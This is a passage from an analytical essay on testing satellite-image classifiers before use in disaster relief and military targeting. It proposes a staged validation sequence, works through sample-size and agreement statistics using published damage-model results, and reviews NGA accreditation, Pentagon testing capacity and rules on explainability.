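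Arquilla says that people attributed the strike to AI's use of old data, and calls it a failure of both human and machine. However, the reporting does not establish that an image classifier examined the school, that a language model suggested or ranked it, or that Maven showed users how old the record was. The Decoder repeats an earlier report that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not show that the school was one of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Central Command declined in March to tell reporters whether AI had played a part.

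### What inspection could have revealed, and what it could not

Inspection could have helped if a classifier had labelled the school "military facility" from a recent image. A tester could have removed the neighbouring base from the image and rerun the classifier to check whether its output depended on the building's surroundings, as the damage models' outputs did.

But the reported error was in a database entry that people had made years before. Even a perfectly readable classifier would not have corrected it, just as it would not correct an outdated building outline.

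A recent image would have shown the play markings and the separate entrance. If the old image's date had been displayed beside the label, an officer would have seen that nobody had confirmed the label for years. A link between the analyst's tool and MIDB would have brought up the 2019 note. A record of who had reviewed the site, and with which images, would have shown whether repeated reviews were independent. The school also had a website and a long public presence online, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes. Comparing the target's coordinates with public information might have been enough to raise doubts about the target.

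Somebody would still have had to act on the answer. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter asking the Pentagon how analysts can formally report concerns about a target and how the Pentagon reviews targets afterwards. A useful rule would automatically suspend a target when an analyst disputes what it is or when its latest image passes a set age, and would require a named officer to record the reason for lifting the suspension. Commanders in a hurry could still lift suspensions, but only one target at a time.

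After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many it had missed. The function needs its own recall figure, measured on records that testers know to be out of date. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale records even before it had this function, and until someone publishes that figure, they have even more reason to skip the check themselves.

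## A validation sequence before operational use

Before deploying a classifier, an organisation can write down the result each test requires and which result would stop approval, so that it avoids depending on an unmeasured system. The table gives one possible sequence. The stages that need fewer resources come first, so that an unsuitable system fails before anyone depends on it.

| Stage | What it must show | What stops approval |
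|---|---|---|
| 1. Written use | Which decision the output supports, where, with which sensor, and the highest acceptable error rates | Nobody will name the decision or the error rates |
| 2. Data audit | Where the images and labels came from, and that the labels mean what users need | Training and test images show the same objects, or the labels measure something else |
| 3. Held-out events and sensors | Acceptable error rates on whole disasters, sites and cameras absent from training | An intended condition fails or has no test cases |
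| 4. Rare and costly groups | Acceptable error rates wherever a mistake does most harm | One group exceeds its limit, whatever the overall score |
| 5. Counterfactual tests | The label stays with the object when testers change its surroundings | The label usually follows the surroundings |
| 6. Adversarial tests | The system withstands cheap deception and tampering | A cheap trick works and no other check would catch it |
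| 7. Reviewer and model together | People decide better with the model than without it | Reviewers accept too many wrong labels |
| 8. Silent running | Good results on live images while decision-makers cannot see them | The output is worse or later than current practice |
| 9. Limited release | Safe use in one region, for decisions people can reverse | A serious error, or use for a decision outside stage 1 |
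| 10. Monitoring | Error rates stay within the limits | A result crosses a limit that the organisation set in advance |

If a system fails the tests, its developers can improve it or ask for a narrower use. An improved model has to go through the tests again because that version is untested.

Attribution maps have no stage of their own, because they only suggest features to change in stage 5.

### Applying the first three stages to a damage model

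Suppose a relief agency wants to use the model that won the xView2 competition, one of the nine models Guo and colleagues tested. It decides that coordinators may use the model's list of damaged buildings to choose which streets to survey first after earthquakes and windstorms, but may not treat an unlisted building as safe. The images must come from optical satellites with pixels 0.3 to 0.8 metres wide, like those in xBD. The model may miss at most 25% of damaged buildings on otherwise intact streets. This limit is invented, and a real agency would have to justify its own.

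Floods would need a separate written use with separate tests, because the surrounding water is part of their damage labels.

A data audit of xBD would raise at least two concerns. Its damage scale counts "visible cracks" as minor damage, but most cracks are too small to show in images with half-metre pixels. The agency should therefore find out what the labellers could see, and whether "no damage" means anything more than "no damage visible from space". The official test images show disasters that also appear in the training images, so the agency cannot use them for stage 3.

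İslahiye, the Turkish town that none of the models had trained on, is a harder test. Guo and colleagues tested the models on 2,496 buildings there, of which 104 were damaged and 72 destroyed. The image taken after the earthquake was misaligned with the building outlines by up to 5 metres, and they corrected this before scoring. A response team would have to make the same correction or expect worse results.

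As described earlier, the three models tested in İslahiye found at most 32% of the destroyed buildings. This shows that a model can fail in a new disaster, although a good result in one town would not have shown that it works in others. The agency should stop here unless it has much better results from several unfamiliar disasters. It could instead train a new model on local labels during each response, but it would need to test the whole procedure, including the labelling, on past disasters.

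### How many cases a test needs

If a model misses a share p of cases, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a miss rate of p or higher, at 95% confidence, when that chance is no more than 5%. This requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a miss rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so testers need 59 cases without a miss. For 1%, it gives 298.1, so they need 299. They can allow a few misses if they test more cases.

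| Misses allowed | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

The test that allows no misses needs the fewest cases, but it rejects many good models. A model that misses only 1% of cases has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59, and so failing. The same model would pass the test that allows up to four misses in 181 cases about 96% of the time.

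Testers have to choose the row before seeing any results, and they should limit the number of attempts. A model that misses exactly 5% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing a 59-case test with no misses. If the supplier can try ten times with fresh cases, the model's chance of passing at least once rises to 39%.

The test cases also have to be of the right kind. Isolated damaged buildings, whose neighbours are mostly intact, make up only 1.3% of the buildings in xBD's test set (704 of 53,850). A random sample of 1,000 buildings would contain about 13 of them, and even if the model found all 13, its miss rate for such buildings could be as high as 21%. Collecting 59 of them by random sampling would take about 4,500 buildings, and collecting 299 would take about 22,900. Isolated damaged buildings are rarer still in BRIGHT, which pairs optical images from before a disaster with radar images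 from after it. They make up about 0.7% of the buildings in its test set (404 of 58,438).

Testers should sort the labelled buildings into groups, deliberately sample the rare groups, and weight each group by its real share when calculating overall accuracy.

These sample sizes assume that the cases are independent, but buildings in one disaster share the same image, the same light and often the same construction. A common correction is

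effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases from each disaster and ρ measures how strongly the model's misses cluster within a disaster (0 means not at all). Suppose testers check 300 isolated damaged buildings, 30 from each of ten disasters, and ρ is 0.1. The 300 cases are then worth about 77 independent ones. If the model misses none, the result supports a miss rate below about 4%, not below 1%. Adding disasters would help much more than adding buildings from the same disasters.

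### Where the competition winner fails

The xView2 winner grades 96.1% of buildings correctly when their neighbours have the same damage, but it misses 279 of the 704 isolated damaged buildings (39.6%). If the buildings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 36% to 43%, well above the agency's limit of 25%. The published figures include floods, so the agency would have to recalculate them for its own use, but the model would pass only if removing the floods lowered the miss rate a great deal.

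Adding the two experts that Guo and colleagues designed would not solve the problem, because the model still misses 268 isolated damaged buildings. The number of isolated intact buildings it wrongly lists as damaged falls further, from 155 to 121 out of 544.

The winner also fails the counterfactual stage. It labelled only 20% of damaged buildings as damaged when the researchers moved them onto intact streets, and it labelled 87% of intact buildings as damaged when the researchers moved them among ruins. A pass mark of 80% correct on both tests would be strict but realistic, because the model that saw only tight crops of each building exceeded it.

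Guo and colleagues also tested the winner on the older composites of single damaged buildings in intact scenes. The winner found 1.7% of those buildings alone and 35% with the two experts. Since models can learn to recognise such composites, the agency should keep its own edited images secret and compare results on them with results on real isolated buildings.

The agency could still consider a narrower use, such as ranking whole districts by the estimated number of damaged buildings. A model that relies on the condition of neighbouring buildings makes fewer mistakes about a district than about a single house. The agency would need to record the ranking as a new use, set a limit for the error in each district's count and test it on unfamiliar disasters. The model would probably still rank districts with scattered damage too low.

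### Testing against an opponent

The adversarial stage is useful even for a relief agency, though few people want to fool its damage maps. Householders cover broken roofs with tarpaulins, and a tester can check whether the model classifies covered roofs as intact. Someone could also add nonexistent buildings to an open map database, perhaps to attract aid. A military tester would start with camouflage netting and decoys.

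The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, recommended permanent red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also found that published attacks often assume unrestricted access to the model, which an opponent is unlikely to have if a military system is well protected.

Passing an adversarial test is weak evidence of safety, because an opponent may try something the testers did not. A buyer can make the result more informative by giving an independent team a fixed budget and recording everything it tries. For example, "Three people failed to hide a vehicle in two weeks with commercial materials" is more useful than "robust to attack".

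### Trials with reviewers, then with live images

A trial of the reviewer and model together should compare the model alone, people alone and people with the model on the same images. The testers should include wrong labels and count how many the reviewers correct. They should use several reviewers, because a trial with only one, even on a hundred images, mostly measures that person's performance.

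The trial can also show that a model too weak to use alone is acceptable as part of a team. If reviewers check only the buildings on the xView2 winner's list, they will find none of the 279 it missed. If they also search the streets that the model marks as intact and find half of the missed buildings, the team's miss rate falls from 40% to 20%, which is within the agency's limit. That search could take so long that the model no longer saves any time, so the trial should record hours as well as errors.

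In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and AI systems perform together. They recommended developing these measures during design and continuing to use them after a system enters service.

The next step is silent running, in which the system processes live images of real events but decision-makers do not see its output. Testers later compare the output with the maps the decision-makers used and with checks on the ground. This reveals practical problems that tests on archived images miss, such as late images and missing building outlines, without putting anyone at risk from a wrong label.

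Comparing the new map with an existing one is not enough. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, outside researchers compared the Microsoft lab's damage map with one from a similar Google model, as Robinson and colleagues report. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the maps agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each map marks 10% of buildings as damaged, they would agree on 82% by chance. Actual agreement on 90% would then give a kappa of 0.44. The two real maps had a kappa of 0.32, which means that they often disagreed about the damaged facilities. A comparison of two maps cannot show which one is right, so somebody has to check a sample on the ground.

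Silent running also takes a long time if each disaster counts as one trial. To show that serious failures occur in fewer than 10% of disasters, testers would need 29 disasters in a row without one. The Microsoft lab has supported 31 responses since early 2023, so even at that pace the test would take more than three years. No agency will wait that long, but it can stop silent running after a handful of disasters if the next stage limits the harm from a failure that has not appeared yet.

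In a limited release, coordinators use the output in one region, for one kind of disaster, and only to choose where to look first. They continue to use their existing survey method. They also send teams to a random sample of buildings the model did not list, because otherwise nobody will learn what it misses. The agency should stop the release if coordinators start crossing unlisted streets off their maps, even if the model's error rates are low.

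### Conditions for withdrawal

An organisation should set the conditions for withdrawing a system before releasing it, because once it relies on the system, it will find reasons to keep it. Suppose the agency has approved a system on the condition that it misses no more than 25% of isolated damaged buildings. After each disaster, the agency checks 20 such buildings that survey teams have found, and suspends the system if it missed nine or more.

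A model that misses exactly 25% of such buildings would trigger this rule by chance about 4% of the time, and one whose miss rate has risen to 70% would trigger it 99% of the time. If the miss rate has risen only to 35%, a single check has just a 24% chance of triggering suspension, so the agency should also combine the results from several disasters. The survey teams have to find the buildings without using the model's list, or the check will leave out the ones the model missed.

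Some changes, such as a new camera, a new supplier of building outlines or a new version of the model, should suspend approval even before any errors appear. The National Academies warn that a system that keeps learning from new data will change after it is tested. They recommend continued testing and instruments that record the system's performance in use. NGA feeds its analysts' observations back into its AI systems, so its test results should include the system's version number as well as the test date.

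Once an organisation has a collection of rare cases, unfamiliar disasters and edited images, it can automatically retest each new version on all of them overnight. It needs to keep the collection away from the developers and replace some of it regularly, or successive versions may gradually become tuned to the test.

### What the NGA accreditation pilot covers

AGAIM (Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models), a pilot run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), is the closest thing US intelligence has to a validation sequence before operational use. GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, includes the analysis of satellite and drone imagery. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then led NGA, said correct models were important because a wrong identification might force the country to apologise, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*.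 He hoped the pilot would lead to a common standard for the whole Pentagon.

NGA (2024) said accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". Accreditation is therefore partly a check on how developers work, and a model developed under a sound procedure can still fail in snow if the procedure did not cover snow. The announcement gives no pass marks and does not mention explanation. It also describes a separate training course, after which coders and users sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly.

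In May 2026 NGA was inviting companies to a 90-day "computer vision model accreditation campaign", according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. The article does not mention AGAIM, so it is unclear whether the campaign continues the pilot or replaces it. Accreditation could help companies win contracts, which gives them a reason to submit models and to keep resubmitting until one passes.

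Little else is public. In July 2026 NGA asked companies about future analytic technologies, and *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) connects this request with NGA's work on accreditation. The details are on a classified website, and companies need a top-secret clearance to respond.

NGA does publish figures for use and speed. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users and fed more than 40 military tools. Commands had told the agency that Maven cut the time to detect an object by as much as 80% in some cases. The testimony contains no error rates and does not mention accreditation.

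Some of this secrecy is justified, because a table of error rates by weather and camouflage would help an opponent hide. But NGA could publish which stages a model has passed, how many cases each test used, and whether the testers were independent of the developers, without revealing where the model is weak. Congress and the military users could see the full results in private.

NGA has also promised a wider framework covering AI governance. Its director said in May 2026 that the framework would appear "very soon", according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026). In mid-June, MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* still described it as forthcoming.

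### Who checks the Pentagon's tests

The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, DOT&E, judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to eliminate functions that the law did not require and to cut civilian staff, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which cites that report, says authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30.

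GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' concern that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". The Pentagon was also trying to field weapons faster. In 2024 the office had received $10.6 million to extend its oversight of programmes on an accelerated route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

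The audit is relevant to whether the Pentagon could run a demanding sequence of tests, although it covers weapons in general and is not direct evidence about image classifiers. Testing classifiers requires specialists in statistics and machine learning, and must be repeated whenever the model changes. An office that is short of people to test aircraft and missiles is unlikely to have many to spare for this work.

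As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its policies for testing weapon systems by the end of the year, according to GAO. GAO had recommended repeated testing throughout development using digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a system. Repeated testing would suit classifiers well, but digital twins have the same weakness as synthetic training images.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 also requires tests of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to the National Academies. It is less clear how far those requirements apply to a classifier inside an intelligence platform that is not itself a weapon.

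In their 2023 study, the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and that no single official below the most senior leaders had the authority to create one. They recommended appointing a general or senior civilian to create this process, but the recommendation is not legally binding.

### What the rules require on explanation

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its principles for AI in the 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* and has published a directive, JSP 936, for putting them into practice. One principle requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. What is appropriate could sensibly differ for an engineer, an analyst and a commander, but this leaves each project to decide how much understanding is enough.

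The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore apply to a civilian rescue service's classifier even if an army's use of the same classifier is exempt. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that set priorities for sending emergency services, which could cover a damage map used to decide where rescue teams go first. A map of forest types would usually not be on the list.

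| Rules or advice | Status | Explanation | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGAIM | Pilot announced in 2024 | Not mentioned in the announcement | Aims, but no pass marks |
| National Academies' advice to the Air Force | Recommendations | AI should be "appropriately explainable" | The full recommendations |
| Pentagon weapon-testing policy | Revision planned for 2026 | Not part of the recommendation on testing that GAO describes | GAO's audits and recommendations |
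| UK Ministry of Defence | Internal policy and directive | Relevant people must have an appropriate understanding | The principles and the directive |
| EU AI Act | Law, with a military exclusion | Users of high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output | The legal text |

None of the wording in the third column would require a developer to prove that an explanation is faithful. A supplier could attach a heat map to every alert and claim to have met any of these standards. A more useful rule would require the supplier to name the features the classifier should rely on and those it should ignore, then report how the classifier's output changes when testers alter each one. Inspectors could check those results without understanding how the network works.

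### When waiting costs lives

The most serious objection to a long sequence of tests is that people may die before it ends. A rescue team needs a map on the first day, and an army that waits for perfect evidence may lose soldiers to a launcher that a mediocre detector would have found. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, NGA's director, made a version of this argument in May 2026 when she said a new office at the agency would "take more acquisition risk to reduce our operational risk", as Breaking Defense reported.

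The objection is right that the fair comparison is with what people would do without the classifier. In a disaster, they would usually make the map themselves, more slowly. European and United Nations mapping services rely on experts to interpret images, and the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team organises volunteers to trace features by hand. Robinson and colleagues consider both approaches valuable but hard to extend to every building in a large city on the first day.

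Suppose volunteers can map a fifth of a city on the first day and find 90% of the damaged buildings there. If damage is spread evenly, they will have found 18% of the city's damaged buildings. A classifier that covers the whole city and finds 60% of them has found more than three times as many. Waiting to use it until it can find 90% could lead to avoidable deaths.

The volunteers' map is blank for four-fifths of the city, so coordinators know that nobody has looked there. The classifier's map is faster to produce and has no blanks, but the damaged buildings it misses look the same as safe ones. It is probably the better choice if coordinators treat "not listed" as "not yet checked". If they treat it as "safe", they could send rescuers away from people who need them. A rule about how people may use the map can therefore save more time than another month of testing.

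Most of the testing can also take place before the emergency. The first seven stages use old disasters, edited images and practice sessions, so only a local check remains on the day. If each building takes 30 seconds, five people could inspect 300 buildings in half an hour. This would be enough to expose a general collapse like the one at Dekle Beach, but not to measure the miss rate for isolated damage.

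Some local checks take almost no extra time. After earthquakes struck the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, the Microsoft lab used its HASTE platform on five satellite scenes containing about 72,000 buildings. It flagged 8,400 as damaged and labelled 3,000 as unknown because cloud hid them. Where the scenes overlapped, it recorded disagreements for reviewers to check, although agreement between scenes does not prove that a label is right.

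How much evidence an organisation should require depends on the consequences of a classifier's errors and whether they can be reversed. If a classifier wrongly flags a building for a drone to inspect, the error wastes a few minutes of flying time. For that purpose, a classifier that has passed the first three stages and does better than a random search may be good enough.

Choosing which street a survey team visits first is harder to reverse, because people may be trapped in the street visited later. For this use, the agency should have results for rare groups, a trial with its own coordinators and random visits to unlisted buildings. If the agency calls off a search because a map shows no damage, it may be unable to reverse that decision while a trapped person is still alive. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take at least 299 relevant cases without a miss, spread over many disasters. No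 published result for the damage models described here comes near that standard, so the agency should not call off a search because of a map.

A strike cannot be reversed. A commander may have good reason to use a little-tested detector to find places worth examining, especially when missiles are already in the air, but that urgency does not make the detector's label better evidence that an object is a launcher. Until the detector has passed tests in the conditions of that war, the identification has to come from something else, such as a recent image that an analyst has read without seeing the label. Analysts make mistakes too, and testers should measure those on the same images. If analysts under time pressure misidentify more targets than the detector does, that is a reason to require stronger confirmation for both.

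An organisation can also approve a system temporarily for an emergency. For example, it could let people use an untested model for 72 hours, solely to decide where to look, and require a random check before anyone extends the period. This lets people use the model immediately and prevents a temporary exception from becoming normal practice without evidence.

Staff shortages, as well as short deadlines, can prevent testing. NGA's campaign allows 90 days to accredit a model, whereas many military programmes take years. Small relief agencies may never have the staff for ten stages, and the Pentagon has cut its testing office. Agencies could share much of the work by keeping common collections of rare cases and publishing the results, so that each would only have to document its own use and test the model with its own people. An organisation that has not prepared this way may have no time to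 test when a disaster comes, but it could have done most of the work in the years before.
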